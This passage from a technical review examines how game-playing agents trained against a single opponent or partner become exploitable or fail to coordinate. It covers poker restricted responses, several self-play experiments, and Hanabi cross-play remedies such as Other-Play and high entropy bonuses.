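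Switching between several focused policies did not eliminate their brittleness. Johanson and colleagues built an adaptive program that chose among full best responses to four targets according to how well each was doing, and another that chose among restricted responses. In matches of 1,000 hands, the program with full best responses owed its whole advantage to A80 and did worse than CFR5 against the other three targets. Against BluffBot and Monash, two competition programs unrelated to the targets, it did poorly, while the program with restricted responses won more than CFR5 did.

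### Ordinary opponents and adapted ones

The table reports results against programs that were not trying to beat the responses. A worst-case opponent could win far more from them, and we can learn little about how much from ordinary matches. Until 2011 nobody could calculate this worst-case loss, called exploitability, in the full game of limit hold'em. Johanson, Waugh and colleagues (2011), in *Accelerating Best Response Calculation in Large Extensive Games*, made this possible by organising the calculation around what both players can see, so that the same work served many combinations of private cards. Evaluating one program still took 76 days of processor time, or just over a day on 72 processors.

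Four programs from a 2010 competition lost between 1 and 9 millibets per hand to Rockhopper, the top-ranked program, so they looked about equally good. Their exploitabilities, measured with this method, were 135, 141, 237 and 399, and Rockhopper's was 300. The most exploitable of the four, PULPO, was deliberately made less safe so that it would win more from weak opponents, and it won the part of the competition that rewarded total winnings. A more exploitable program can therefore get better results as long as its opponents don't change.

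The 2011 calculations also show a weakness in the earlier curves, which measure exploitability only within an abstraction. As the researchers ran an equilibrium calculation for longer, exploitability in the abstraction kept falling. In the full game it fell quickly at first and then slowly rose, because the policy was over-fitting to the abstraction, even though it was not being trained against a particular opponent. An improvement in the abstraction therefore need not carry over to the full game.

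A small experiment shows how much more a flawed player can lose when its opponent adapts. *A Structural Threshold in Decision Capacity Governs Collapse in Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (Kujur, 2026) used Kuhn poker, in which two players each put in one chip and receive one card from a deck of jack, queen and king. The first player loses about 0.056 chips per hand in equilibrium. Partway through training, Kujur removed this player's ability to bet or call, so it could only check and then fold to any bet.

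Against a fixed equilibrium opponent, the damaged player lost 0.228 chips per hand, close to the loss calculated from the game's rules and the opponent's strategy. After a check, the opponent always bets with a king and wins one chip. With a queen it checks, and the players break even on average. With a jack it bets a third of the time and wins one chip, and otherwise checks and loses one, so it loses a third of a chip on average. Over the three cards, the damaged player therefore loses an average of 2/9 of a chip, or 0.222, per hand.

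When the opponent kept learning, the loss rose to 0.926 per hand. The best reply is to bet every time, which wins one chip per hand, but the learning opponent won slightly less because it still tried random actions. Relative to the value of the game, the loss from the same flaw was about five times as large against the opponent that adapted. In another version, the damaged player could not open the betting but could still choose whether to call or fold. It lost only 0.065 to a learning opponent, so adaptation caused large losses only when the flaw left a lot to exploit.

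Kujur damaged this policy deliberately and did not fit it to any target, so the experiment provides no evidence about whether focus creates such flaws. It does show that a test against fixed opponents can miss most of the harm from an existing flaw.

### When the model of the target is wrong

The table's results for S1239 do not fit a simple trade-off between gain and safety. The restricted response to S1239 won 111 millibets per hand against it, more than the 106 won by the full best response. The full response was the best possible reply to the model of S1239 in the abstraction, but not to the actual program.

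Johanson and Bowling examined this problem in 2009 with a mildly flawed target policy. They had calculated it for a version of poker that pays the winner 7% extra, so it bet too aggressively in the normal game. In their abstraction, no opponent could win more than 28 millibets per hand from it. They built a model of the target from one million of its games and calculated restricted responses for nine values of p.

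As p rose, the responses won more from the model, but their winnings against the real program fell markedly at higher values of p. With fewer than 100,000 games of data, raising p made the responses both more exploitable and less successful against the target. Some did worse than an equilibrium policy, which uses no information about the opponent.

The target did not change or adapt in any of these tests. The policy was fitted to an inaccurate copy of the target, so when it played the real program, it was in effect facing a different opponent. A trade-off cannot explain this loss, because the agent took on more risk and also won less against its intended opponent. Better data would help, which suggests that the loss came from gaps in the agent's experience.

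Johanson and Bowling replaced the single value of p with a separate probability for each situation. An agent sees the first decisions of a hand far more often than those that follow several raises, so its model of the target is more reliable early in a hand. Their *data-biased response* therefore sets each probability according to how many times the agent has seen the target act in that situation. If there are no observations, the probability is zero, and the agent prepares for a worst-case opponent instead of assuming that the target will call.

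One of their rules raises the probability in proportion to the number of observations, reaching the maximum at ten. If the maximum is 0.8 and the agent has seen five decisions in a situation, the opponent must follow the model there with probability 0.4. Another rule multiplies the maximum by n/(n + 1) after n observations, giving 0.67 in the same case. They also tried a rule that sets the probability to the maximum after a single observation.

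The single-observation rule still over-fitted, even though it never used the guess that the target would call. Frequencies estimated from a handful of observations were therefore also misleading. Rules that required more evidence avoided the decline against the real target even when the maximum was 1. With only 100 or 1,000 games, their responses gained little, but they also became only marginally more exploitable as long as the maximum stayed below 1. These rules also benefited somewhat from games that the target had played against itself, which had been useless to ordinary restricted responses.

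A single number for focus therefore may not show how focus varies across situations. A policy may be closely fitted to its target in familiar situations and cautious in unfamiliar ones. Such a policy can do better against the target and be less brittle than one with moderate focus everywhere, though it will still be exploitable where it is closely fitted.

### Larger games and unknown opponents

Restricted responses require a calculation over the whole game, which is impractical in the largest games. A 2021 method by Milec and colleagues instead looks only a few moves ahead and estimates the value of what follows. Without any safeguard, the method wins heavily against a known opponent. It won 1.774 big blinds per hand from SlumBot, a public program for no-limit hold'em, compared with 1.388 and 1.259 for two earlier methods. But Milec and colleagues describe such best responses as brittle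 and recommend restricted ones for actual play.

That method estimates values as if both players play perfectly beyond the last move examined, so the agent cannot exploit later mistakes. In 2025, Milec and colleagues replaced this assumption with a small set of complete strategies. At the limit of the search, the agent chooses one of these strategies for the rest of the game, and the opponent model supplies the replies. At p = 1, this raised winnings in Leduc from 1 to 2.3 chips per hand against one flawed opponent and from 1 to 4.2 against another. Against 1,000 randomly generated opponents, the improvement was small, from 2.475 to 2.536.

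At lower values of p, the new method usually came closer than the old one to the best available balance between gain and exploitability. But it could not produce an unexploitable policy in Leduc even at p = 0, because its set contained just two strategies, one passive and one aggressive. Exploitability in a large game can therefore come from a crude approximation as well as from focus on one opponent. To distinguish these causes, a researcher has to check how exploitable the same method's policy is without that focus.

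Li and Huang's 2026 method deals with an opponent whose habits are unknown at the start. The agent begins with equilibrium play and groups the opponent's decisions by hand strength and by whether the opponent faces a raise. It treats a deviation from equilibrium as real only when the whole confidence interval for an action's frequency lies more than 0.10 from the equilibrium frequency. It then assumes the smallest deviation that the interval allows. At six points in an 800-hand match, the agent reconsiders p, and it adopts a new restricted response only if that response's calculated exploitability is at most 0.15.

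The agent played 24 Leduc opponents, half with one or two blatant mistakes and half with slight errors throughout their play. By the last fifth of the match, it was gaining an average of 0.209 chips per hand. A method that switched to a full best response only after proving that the switch would make money gained 0.034. An agent that knew exactly how each opponent played could have gained 1.169, so playing cautiously still meant giving up most of the possible winnings.

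A third method used the same estimates as the agent but chose at random each hand between a best response and equilibrium play. It gained slightly more than the agent, 0.227, but its exploitability reached 2.04, nearly 14 times the agent's limit. Policies that win about the same amount from their targets can therefore differ greatly in how much an adapted opponent could win from them.

Li and Huang also tested this with an opponent that made large errors until the agent started to exploit them, then switched to a best response against the agent. The agent lost an average of 0.009 chips per hand over the match with the limit on exploitability, and 1.25 without it. The opponent, the game and the error-detection method were the same in both cases, so fitting more strongly to the opponent greatly increased the agent's losses when that opponent adapted.

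The agent's gains depend on having enough data to find a weakness. A version with a different statistical test exploited one of the 12 opponents with slight errors in 800-hand matches, five in 2,400-hand matches and seven in 5,000-hand matches. In a larger version of Leduc with five card ranks, three opponents made blunders worth at least 1.3 chips per hand to a best response. The agent gained nothing from them in 800 hands because they blundered in situations that came up too rarely.

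## Experiments that train against one rival

In the poker experiments, researchers calculated most of the focused policies, so each was close to the best reply to a model of its target. Training a neural network doesn't guarantee this. A network that does badly against an unfamiliar opponent may be closely fitted to its old rival, or it may have learned little. To tell these apart, an experiment has to train one policy against a single rival and another against several, then test both against the old rival and new ones, and few experiments do all of this.

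The rival may be frozen, or it may learn alongside the agent. A learning rival keeps changing, but only in response to this one agent, so the pair may end up in situations that no other players would produce.

### How far back to look for opponents

*Emergent Complexity via Multi-Agent Competition* describes sumo matches between simulated robots, either humanoids or four-legged "ants", that try to knock each other down or push each other out of a round ring. The researchers trained three policies together, drawing each one's opponents from the current and past versions of all three. They also trained three policies separately by self-play, then played the best policy from each set against the other for 800 games. The humanoid trained with others won clearly more often, but the two ants did about equally well. The researchers suspect that ants from different runs behave too similarly for training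 them together to add much variety, which would mean that the number of opponents matters less than how differently they behave.

They also ran a rarer kind of test, in which the focus on one opponent varies by degrees. Each learner trained against past versions of its opponent, and the researchers varied how far back these versions went. They then played the four resulting agents against one another at 30 points in training, with 800 games each time. The remaining games in each total were draws.

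| Past versions used in training | Humanoid wins | Humanoid losses | Ant wins | Ant losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latest only | 25% | 53% | 34% | 41% |
| Most recent fifth | 40% | 40% | 36% | 42% |
| Most recent half | 63% | 17% | 36% | 41% |
| Whole history | 35% | 54% | 50% | 32% |

For the humanoids, a wider range of opponents improved results up to a point and then made them worse. The researchers' explanation is that an untrained humanoid cannot stand, so an agent learns little from playing against it, whereas even an untrained ant is a fair opponent in a small ring. More varied opponents seem to help only when the agent can learn from playing them.

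However, this test measures overall strength, not brittleness, because it does not compare each agent's results against its training rival with its results against the others. When agents trained against the latest version, one side also often got ahead early and the other never recovered, so agents trained this way may have been weak against everyone.

### A collapse that self-play scores missed

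Territory Paint Wars is a game for two agents on a 10-by-10 grid. Each agent paints the squares it crosses and can lock a square so that the other cannot take it back. Whoever holds more squares after 250 steps wins. Singh (2026), in *Territory Paint Wars*, trained two separate networks against each other and tested one of them against an opponent that moved at random. The network won 73.5% of these tests after 8,000 games of training but only 21.6% after 12,000, whereas a random player would have won half. Its win rate against its training rival stayed at about half throughout this decline because the two were adapting to each other, so that win rate did not reveal the problem.

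Singh then replaced the rival with the random player in 20% of training games. Ten such runs averaged 77.1% against the random player after 12,000 games, with a standard deviation of 12.6 points and a range from 55.7% to 93.9%.

The evidence for the collapse comes from a single run, so it is unclear how often training without the random player fails. The test also favours the repaired agents, because each had played roughly 2,400 training games against the random player. Their success against it does not show that they could handle an opponent they had not trained against.

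Two of Singh's other runs included the random player in a fifth of training games, but each left out another part of the training method. One fed the network raw numbers on very different scales, and its agent won 12.6% of games against the random player. The other used a cruder way of crediting early moves for later rewards, and its agent won 9.6%. Singh attributes the first failure to the same over-fitting, since that agent had been winning 97% to 100% of its recent training games. But both agents had regularly practised against the random player, so narrow exposure cannot fully explain their failure. A fault in learning may also have contributed to the original collapse.

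Singh describes the collapsed pair as a Nash equilibrium between two specialised policies. But an equilibrium policy in this symmetric game would at least break even against any opponent, so an agent that loses most of its games to a random player cannot be playing an equilibrium of the win-loss game. (The agents were also rewarded for painting and locking squares, so their training game was not strictly zero-sum.) An unavoidable trade-off is also unlikely to explain the losses, because a random player neither looks for weaknesses nor plays soundly enough to benefit from them without looking. A more plausible cause is that the agents had little training in the positions they faced, since random moves produce positions that two practised players would rarely reach.

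Losing to a random player is a clear sign that a policy has a problem, but beating one is weak evidence that it is robust. A random player doesn't plan, defend or adapt, so a policy that beats it 94% of the time could still lose to a competent opponent it hasn't trained against. An opponent from a separate training run would better test how the policy handles an ordinary change of opponent, and one trained to attack the finished policy would better test the worst case.

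### Racing drones that learned to share the course

Geles, Bauersfeld and colleagues (2026), in *Superhuman Safe and Agile Racing through Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, compared several ways of training small quadrotor drones to race through seven gates. In one method, four drones trained together in simulation, each with its own network. They learned to avoid one another almost perfectly by flying different lines. When the researchers then raced each policy against copies of itself in four-drone races, the drones completed only about 60% of the course on average, presumably because copies of one policy tend to fly the same line.

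The way the drones share out the racing lines looks like an arbitrary convention. Many arrangements would work, as long as no two drones take the same line, and each group settles on one of them. The racers are rivals, but two that collide both lose, as in the game of Chicken.

Two other methods gave each learner more varied opponents. In the first, the learner raced older versions of itself. The second, league training, is modelled on the training of a StarCraft-playing agent. In league training, the learner raced older versions of itself 75% of the time and otherwise raced policies from a fixed pool of 20. Four of these had trained alone, with no view of other drones, and sixteen had trained in groups. Policies from both methods completed about 90% of the course when racing copies of themselves. With eight drones, twice as many as in training, league-trained policies completed 56% of the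 course, more than policies trained only against older versions of themselves.

The 60% and 90% figures are not directly comparable, because a drone that trained against its own older versions has already raced opponents fairly similar to its copies, whereas a drone from a group of four has never raced a copy of itself. The researchers ran a fairer test, with 64,000 simulated races among policies from all the training methods. Drones trained against their older versions completed about 80% of the course, and league-trained drones completed the most.

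The league-trained drones were about as fast as the others, averaging 4.96 seconds a lap, compared with 5.02 for drones trained in groups and 4.93 for drones trained alone, which crashed in most races. But the league-trained drones had an advantage in this test too, because their training pool contained the same kinds of policy as the test pool.

A human pilot is a better example of an unfamiliar opponent. In each of four real-world races, three league-trained drones flew against a Swiss champion. The drones completed 92% of the course on average, and the pilot completed 58%. Only league-trained drones flew in these races, so the results do not show how much training against varied opponents contributed.

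### Does training against one rival at least beat that rival?

An agent that trains against only one opponent should at least do well against that opponent, and ideally it would learn a best response. Patwa (2026), in *Self-Play Reinforcement Learning under Imperfect Information in Big 2*, found that such training may not get close to a best response.

Big 2 is a card game in which four players each try to be the first to get rid of their 13 cards. Patwa wrote three scripted players, Random, Greedy and Smart, of which Smart is the strongest. Some agents trained only against Smart, some against current copies of themselves, and some against a mixture that included older copies. Each agent trained for 320,000 games. Patwa used two learning methods: PPO, which adjusts the policy directly, and Monte Carlo Q, which learns to predict the final score after each possible action. In testing, each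 agent played 1,000 games against three copies of one scripted player, so an agent no better than its opponents would win 25% of games.

| Method | Training opponents | Wins against Random | Wins against Greedy | Wins against Smart |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | Current self | 90.1% | 64.8% | 43.5% |
| PPO | Older copies included | 88.7% | 61.6% | 40.6% |
| PPO | Smart only | 83.9% | 55.4% | 37.8% |
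| Monte Carlo Q | Current self | 80.5% | 50.2% | 32.5% |
| Monte Carlo Q | Older copies included | 75.4% | 44.1% | 28.8% |
| Monte Carlo Q | Smart only | 77.9% | 46.7% | 29.9% |

With both methods, the agent trained only against Smart did worse against Smart than the agent trained only against its current self. Patwa suggests that Smart, which follows fixed rules, keeps leading the game into the same kinds of position, so the learner explores too little. An agent that plays against itself also faces opponents that improve at its own pace. Playing against older copies of itself did not help, possibly because the agent spent part of its training on mistakes it had already learned to exploit. Patwa thinks older copies might make agents more robust with longer training.

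A simpler possible explanation is that self-play provided roughly four times as many decisions to learn from in the same number of games. An agent playing against its current self learned from the decisions made in all four seats, but an agent playing against Smart learned from only one seat.

Each result also comes from a single training run. Luck in the test games could easily explain the 2.9-point gap between PPO with and without older copies, but less easily the 5.7-point gap between self-play and Smart-only training. When Patwa added a reward for keeping the agent's choices varied, a change unrelated to opponents, the win rate of PPO self-play against Smart rose by more than either gap, from 37.1% to 43.5%.

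The theory still holds, because the Smart-only agents were clearly not best responses to Smart. They trained against only that opponent but were poorly fitted to it. This also makes the experiment weak evidence of brittleness. The Smart-only PPO agent trailed the self-play agent by 5.7 points against Smart, and by only somewhat more against the two opponents it had not trained against (6.2 points against Random and 9.4 against Greedy).

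In tic-tac-toe, training against one opponent did help. In *MARSHAL*, Yuan, Xu and colleagues (2025) used reinforcement learning to train a small language model to play games. One version trained against itself, and another trained only against a fixed program that simulates 100 continuations before each move. The researchers tested both versions over 1,000 games against this program and a stronger one that simulates 1,000 continuations. The table shows the average result, with a win worth 1, a draw 0 and a loss −1.

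| Model | Against the weaker program, moving first | Against the weaker program, moving second | Against the stronger program, moving first | Against the stronger program, moving second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.40 | −0.63 | −0.37 | −0.69 |
| After self-play | 0.51 | −0.36 | −0.28 | −0.38 |
| After training against the weaker program | 0.76 | −0.16 | −0.38 | −0.16 |

The model that trained against the weaker program did much better against it than the self-play model did. Against the stronger program, it kept this advantage when it moved second, but did no better than the untrained model when it moved first. It may have learned to exploit blunders that the stronger program doesn't make.

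Averaged over both positions, the result of the model trained against one rival fell by 0.57 when the stronger program replaced the weaker one, compared with a fall of 0.40 for the self-play model. It was therefore more brittle, but it still did slightly better than the self-play model against the stronger program (−0.27 compared with −0.33). Its fall was larger because it had outperformed the self-play model by a wider margin against the weaker program.

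Yuan and colleagues repeated the comparison in Kuhn poker, where the fixed opponent followed an equilibrium policy. The model trained against this opponent lost an average of 0.114 chips per hand to it when moving first and 0.117 when moving second. The self-play model lost 0.107 and 0.103. Over 1,000 hands, luck could easily produce differences this small. A model may learn little from training against an equilibrium opponent, because some of its choices do equally well on average against that opponent.

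### New opponents and new games

Much of Yuan and colleagues' evidence for over-fitting comes from games other than the one used in training. After training against the equilibrium policy in Kuhn poker, the model lost every test game of tic-tac-toe and Connect Four and scored zero in Hanabi. This failure differs from brittleness because the game changed.

The trained model's poor results in tic-tac-toe may not reflect bad strategy. Choosing legal moves at random would win an occasional game, and the untrained model did reasonably well. According to the prompts, a badly formatted answer would lose the game at once, so the trained model may have lost because it no longer answered in the required format. Either way, its tic-tac-toe results do not show how it would play Kuhn poker against a new opponent.

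The tic-tac-toe specialist had more mixed results outside tic-tac-toe. It did worse than the self-play model in Connect Four and Hanabi, but better in two kinds of poker when moving second. It averaged 65.9 on seven benchmarks of mathematics and question answering, compared with 63.5 for the self-play model. The specialist was therefore more brittle against a new opponent without being worse on every new task.

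*Search Self-play* (Lu, Wen and colleagues, 2025) studies a case between a new opponent and a new game. A language model plays two roles. As proposer, it writes a question whose answer it already knows, and as solver, it tries to find the answer with a search engine. The proposer earns more reward the more often the solver fails, but a check removes questions that cannot be answered from the proposer's own search results.

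When the model learned both roles, proposer and solver, its average score on seven question-answering benchmarks rose from 41.5 to 49.5. When the researchers froze the proposer and trained only the solver, the average reached 44.2. The solver soon answered about 90% of the frozen proposer's questions correctly. On two benchmarks that the researchers tracked during training, its accuracy rose and then fell.

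That fall is useful evidence because the proposer stayed the same while the solver trained against it for longer. Beyond some point, more training on one source of questions seems to have made the solver worse at answering questions from other sources. The drop in Singh's experiment between 8,000 and 12,000 games is similar, although the rival there was also learning.

The gap between 44.2 and 49.5 is harder to interpret because the full version differed from the frozen one in the variety of questions, their difficulty and the skills that the model practised. A frozen proposer cannot make its questions more difficult, and Lu and colleagues attribute the solver's limited progress to this. In the full version, the model also practised writing questions. Training it only to write questions barely changed its average score, but raised its accuracy on one benchmark from 44.2 to 52.4.

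The same problem affects the Big 2 experiment, because Smart never improves but a copy of the learner does. To separate the effect of opponent variety from that of opponent difficulty, researchers could train one agent against a single frozen opponent and another against several frozen opponents of the same strength that play differently, with both agents learning from the same number of decisions. None of these experiments included that comparison.

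### When practice helps and when it hurts

The agents described so far specialise by changing the weights of a neural network. A language-model agent can also specialise by keeping notes. In *PillagerBench*, Schipper, Zhang and colleagues (2025) built a team of two such agents to compete in the video game Minecraft. The language model never changes, but after each two-minute match the system revises its written tactics, its record of what each action requires and produces, and its guess at the opponents' plan.

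In Mushroom War, each team clears slime from its own area so that mushrooms grow there, then harvests them. In Dash & Dine, both teams gather ingredients from the same farms and turn them into food. Opponents can interfere in both contests, but in Dash & Dine they can also replace crops that a team's recipes depend on.

The researchers let the team play five matches against one scripted opponent and saved its notes. The team then played a sixth match against each of the scripted opponents, starting from those saved notes each time. The researchers did this for all five opponents in each contest and repeated the procedure three times. Every opponent therefore appeared both as the familiar rival and as a stranger, which prevents differences in the opponents' strength from distorting the comparison. Most of the other experiments lack this control.

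In Dash & Dine, the team's win rate was 60% against the familiar opponent and 44% against the others. In Mushroom War, it was 33% in both cases, which Schipper and colleagues take as a sign that specialisation matters less there. However, the team's average points margin fell by similar amounts in both games, from 0.3 to −3.7 in Mushroom War and from 2.7 to −2.0 in Dash & Dine, which suggests otherwise. The figures for familiar opponents rest on only 15 matches per contest, so one extra win would change the win rate by almost seven percentage points. The average margin against unfamiliar opponents was better than in the team's first match, so some of what it learned carried over.

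A second experiment varied the amount of practice. The team played 20 matches against a copy of itself, and after every five matches the researchers tested it against all the scripted opponents. They repeated this three times. In Mushroom War, the team's average margin improved from −8 to −1.8 after 15 matches. In Dash & Dine, the margin worsened from 3 to −5.2 after 20.

Schipper and colleagues explain the contrast by how much the opponent matters in each contest. In Mushroom War, a team gains most by doing its own work efficiently, which helps against any opponent. In Dash & Dine, a good plan depends more on what the other team does. This explanation agrees with the theoretical prediction that training against one opponent does little harm when agents barely affect each other, but two contests that differ in many ways are weak evidence for that prediction.

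Practice against one rival can teach general skills as well as habits that suit only that rival, and a test against unfamiliar opponents measures the combined effect. In Mushroom War, the drop in the team's margin shows that it became fitted to particular opponents, but its general improvement could still outweigh that during self-play. The same process might explain why scores in Singh's and Lu and colleagues' experiments first rose and then fell. Early training would mostly build general skill, and once there was little of that left to learn from the same rival, further training would mainly fit the policy more closely to that rival.

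## Experiments that swap partners trained apart

When an agent does worse against a new rival, the new rival may just be stronger. Researchers can rule this out by swapping partners between training runs that differ only in the random seed. Each policy plays with its own partner and with partners from other runs, so both average scores cover the same policies. If the average score falls after the swap, the cause must be how the policies fit together.

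A basic swap does not vary how many partners an agent trains with, because every agent has trained with only one. It can still show in which tasks this narrow training does harm, and which changes to the training reduce the harm.

### The same training in five settings

Lanctot and colleagues called the problem *joint-policy correlation*, meaning that policies that learn together come to depend on each other. They measured it in small grid worlds where each agent sees 17 squares ahead, 10 to either side and 2 behind. In laser tag, an agent scores a point by hitting the other twice with a light beam, which sends the other agent back to a starting position. In gathering, the agents collect apples that grow back. In pathfinding, both agents score when both have reached their destinations.

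The table shows the average total reward of a pair, first for agents that simply learned side by side and then for agents trained with a remedy the researchers designed.

| Game | Side by side: own partner | Side by side: stranger | Loss | Remedy: own partner | Remedy: stranger | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laser tag, smallest map | 30.44 | 20.03 | 34.2% | 28.20 | 26.63 | 5.5% |
| Laser tag, middle map | 23.06 | 9.06 | 62.5% | 27.00 | 23.45 | 8.2% |
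| Laser tag, largest map | 20.15 | 5.71 | 71.7% | 18.72 | 15.90 | 15.0% |
| Gathering | 147.34 | 146.89 | 0.3% | 139.70 | 138.74 | 0.7% |
| Pathfinding | 108.73 | 106.32 | 2.2% | 90.15 | 91.49 | none |

(The losses printed for the middle map do not match the averages beside them, which give 60.7% and 13.1%. The pattern is the same either way.)

Agents trained by the same method, with the same narrow exposure, lost almost no reward in two games but up to 72% in the third, laser tag. Narrow exposure is therefore not enough to make a policy brittle. An agent walking to its own destination or collecting apples can ignore its partner, but in laser tag each agent's score depends on where the other one goes.

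Although the agents in laser tag shoot at each other, a hit costs the target no points, so their total reward measures how often they tag each other. Agents that trained together have probably learned where their partner tends to appear and which way it then moves. That knowledge would matter more on a larger map, where an agent sees less of the world at once, and Lanctot and colleagues link the growing loss to this more limited view. But the three maps also differ in layout, so comparing them cannot show how much of the increase comes from visibility.

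### Training against a mixture of policies

The remedy, *policy-space response oracles*, trains each new policy against a mixture of earlier ones. It works as follows:

1. Each player starts with one policy, which acts at random.
2. The researchers play every combination of the existing policies and record the average rewards in a table.
3. From this table they calculate a mixture for each player, which gives each policy a probability of being chosen.
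4. Each player trains a new policy by reinforcement learning. In every episode, its opponent or partner is a frozen policy drawn from the other player's mixture.
5. The new policies join the pool, and the process returns to the second step.

Several older methods differ from this one only in the mixture. If the mixture contains only the newest policy, each side keeps responding to the other's latest policy. If it weights all earlier policies equally, the result is the classic method of fictitious play. The mixture can also be an equilibrium of the table, but Lanctot and colleagues warn that the responses would over-fit to that equilibrium, so they instead guarantee every policy in the pool a minimum probability.

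Training one policy after another is slow, so for the grid worlds they fixed the number of levels in advance and trained all levels at once. Each level's policy learns against a mixture of the policies at lower levels. With ten levels, laser-tag agents lost only 5.5% to 15% of their reward when they played with agents trained separately. On the largest map, three levels cut the loss from 71.7% to 24.6%, five cut it to 15.6%, and ten made almost no further difference.

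These agents also used a mixture when tested. When the researchers tested only the top-level policy, the loss rose to 14.7% on the smallest map and 27% on the middle one, but fell slightly to 11.8% on the largest. Most of the benefit therefore came from the training.

In gathering and pathfinding, where there had been no problem to solve, agents trained with the remedy earned less with partners they had not trained with than agents that had learned together did. They earned 6% less in gathering and 14% less in pathfinding. A low cross-play loss is not useful if the agents do worse with every partner.

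The remedy may have helped the laser-tag agents by making separate runs more alike, as well as by widening each agent's experience. Every run starts from the same random policy, so the first-level policies of separate runs are trained against the same opponent, and later levels build on them. This may lead separate runs to similar habits, which would reduce the loss from swapping partners even if each agent's experience were no wider. The loss could therefore still be due to either untrained situations or arbitrary conventions.

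### Hanabi and private codes

Hanabi provides much better evidence about conventions. Players see each other's cards but not their own, and must work together to play the cards of five colours, each in order from 1 to 5. They have a limited supply of hints, each of which identifies all the cards of one colour or one number in another player's hand. Three mistakes end the game, and a perfect score is 25. Because hints are scarce, players gain a lot by agreeing on extra meanings for them.

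Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020), in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, use a simpler game to illustrate the problem. Two players each choose one of ten levers. If they choose the same lever, they score 1 point, except for one particular lever that scores only 0.9. Agents trained together settle on one of the nine 1-point levers. But nothing distinguishes these nine, so agents from separate runs match about one time in nine and average 0.11. If they all chose the 0.9 lever, they would average 0.9.

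Other-Play finds such solutions by relabelling the game during training. Hanabi's rules treat all colours alike, so the method shuffles the colour names separately for each player at the start of each training game. What one agent sees as red may be blue to its partner, which stops a private code such as "a red hint means discard your first card" from working. The agent still trains only with copies of itself, but it can no longer rely on them to have made the same arbitrary choices.

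The researchers trained 12 agents with each of four methods, using four network designs and three seeds per design. In two of the methods, the agent also learned to predict whether each of its cards was playable.

| Training method | Score with own partner | Score with strangers | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary self-play | 23.97 | 2.52 | 89% |
| Other-Play | 23.93 | 15.32 | 36% |
| Self-play with prediction task | 24.09 | 17.65 | 27% |
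| Other-Play with prediction task | 24.06 | 22.07 | 8% |

All four methods produced equally good pairs, but the loss from swapping partners ranged from 8% to 89%. How well an agent plays with its own partner therefore barely predicts how well it will play with a stranger. The result is also evidence against an unavoidable trade-off between compatibility and score in Hanabi, because Other-Play made agents far more compatible without meaningfully lowering their scores with their own partners.

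The agents' habits fit this reading. One ordinary self-play agent used a hint of a certain colour to tell its partner to discard its first card, while an agent from another run took the same hint as an instruction to play its second card. Other-Play removed codes that depend on a particular colour, but not all codes. One of its agents used a hint of any colour to mean "play your fifth card", which still works when the colours are swapped. With the smallest network, Other-Play agents from separate runs cooperated almost perfectly, but with larger networks more strategies appeared and scores fell.

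Hu and colleagues then tested two agents with 20 members of a board game club, who knew Hanabi but were not experts. Each person played one game with an Other-Play agent and one with a leading self-play agent. Two people played each deck, so that both agents faced the same cards. The Other-Play agent averaged 15.75 points and the self-play agent 9.15. The Other-Play agent scored higher on 15 of the 20 decks and tied on two.

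That self-play agent had scored 23.99 with its own partner. Its score was 3 points lower, at 20.99, with agents that differed from it only in their seed, and almost 15 points lower with people. Some of the drop with people reflects the players' modest skill, but the Other-Play agent lost much less with the same players. Swaps between similar agents can therefore badly understate how brittle an agent will be with people.

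Hu and colleagues also tried training in levels, starting from a random policy, and got poor results. Their agents took days to train and never averaged as much as 7 points with partners they hadn't trained with. Cui, Hu and colleagues later made the approach competitive by training all levels at the same time, much as Lanctot and colleagues had done in laser tag (*K-level Reasoning for Zero-Shot Coordination in Hanabi*, 2022).

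### Where Hanabi and Overcooked stand now

By 2025 a much simpler change had nearly closed the gap in Hanabi. Reinforcement learning often includes an *entropy bonus*, which rewards an agent for keeping some randomness in its choices. In *High Entropy Regularization Leads to Symmetry-Equivariant Policies in Dec-POMDPs*, Forkel, Ruhdorfer and colleagues (2025) raised this bonus well above its usual size. They used independent PPO, in which each agent learns with PPO and treats the others as part of its environment. After training, they removed the randomness, so each agent always took its most probable action.

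| Players | Small bonus: own team | Small bonus: strangers | Large bonus: own team | Large bonus: strangers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 24.51 | 15.45 | 24.48 | 24.45 |
| 3 | 24.76 | 3.57 | 24.48 | 24.28 |
| 4 | 24.59 | 0.31 | 24.34 | 24.10 |
| 5 | 24.09 | 0.32 | 23.32 | 21.27 |

With the small bonus, the loss rose from 37% for two players to 99% for four, presumably because more separately trained agents had to share the same code. With the large bonus, it was about 1% or less for up to four players. With five players it was 9%, and a different network design raised the separately trained agents' score to 23.59. Each figure comes from only four or five training runs, but the differences are very large.

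The method works because an agent gains little by reading a hidden meaning into the actions of a partner that often acts at random. Early chance differences between runs therefore do not grow into separate private codes. Forkel and colleagues proved a version of this for an idealised learner that follows exact gradients and stores a separate entry for every situation. With a large enough bonus, the learner reaches the same policy from any starting point, and that policy treats interchangeable options alike. However, a random partner also leads the agent into more varied situations, so wider experience may account for some of the improvement.

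Compatibility sometimes requires a larger loss of score. In one of their examples, Alice sees a cat or a dog and Bob must guess which, for 10 points if he is right and −10 if he is wrong. Alice can flip a switch that Bob sees, give up 3 points to show him the animal, or end the game for 1 point. Flipping the switch loses no points, so pairs that agree on a code for it score 10, but a pair with opposite codes scores −10. Showing the animal earns 7 with any partner, and training with a large enough bonus leads Alice to do this. If she must give up 8 points instead of 3, showing the animal could still earn 2, but the same training leads her to end the game for 1. While Bob's guesses are still partly random, showing him the animal earns less on average than ending the game.

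Overcooked, a video game in which cooks share a small kitchen, became a standard test after Carroll, Shah and colleagues published *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* in 2019. Hu and colleagues cite that work to support the claim that self-play in complex games usually produces strategies unlike those of people. Carroll, Shah and colleagues built a model of human play from recorded behaviour and trained an agent to respond to it. This fits the agent more closely to a target, but the target resembles the partners the agent will meet. Fitting an agent to a good model of its eventual partners may therefore make it less brittle with people.

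In the standard Overcooked kitchens, Forkel and colleagues found that the gap between scores with familiar partners and scores with strangers also closed as the entropy bonus rose. The best scores with strangers sometimes came at a bonus of 0.50, whereas earlier work had used at most 0.1. The method failed in Yokai, a cooperative game that researchers have proposed as a successor to Hanabi, because the gap closed only when the bonus was so large that the agents learned almost nothing.

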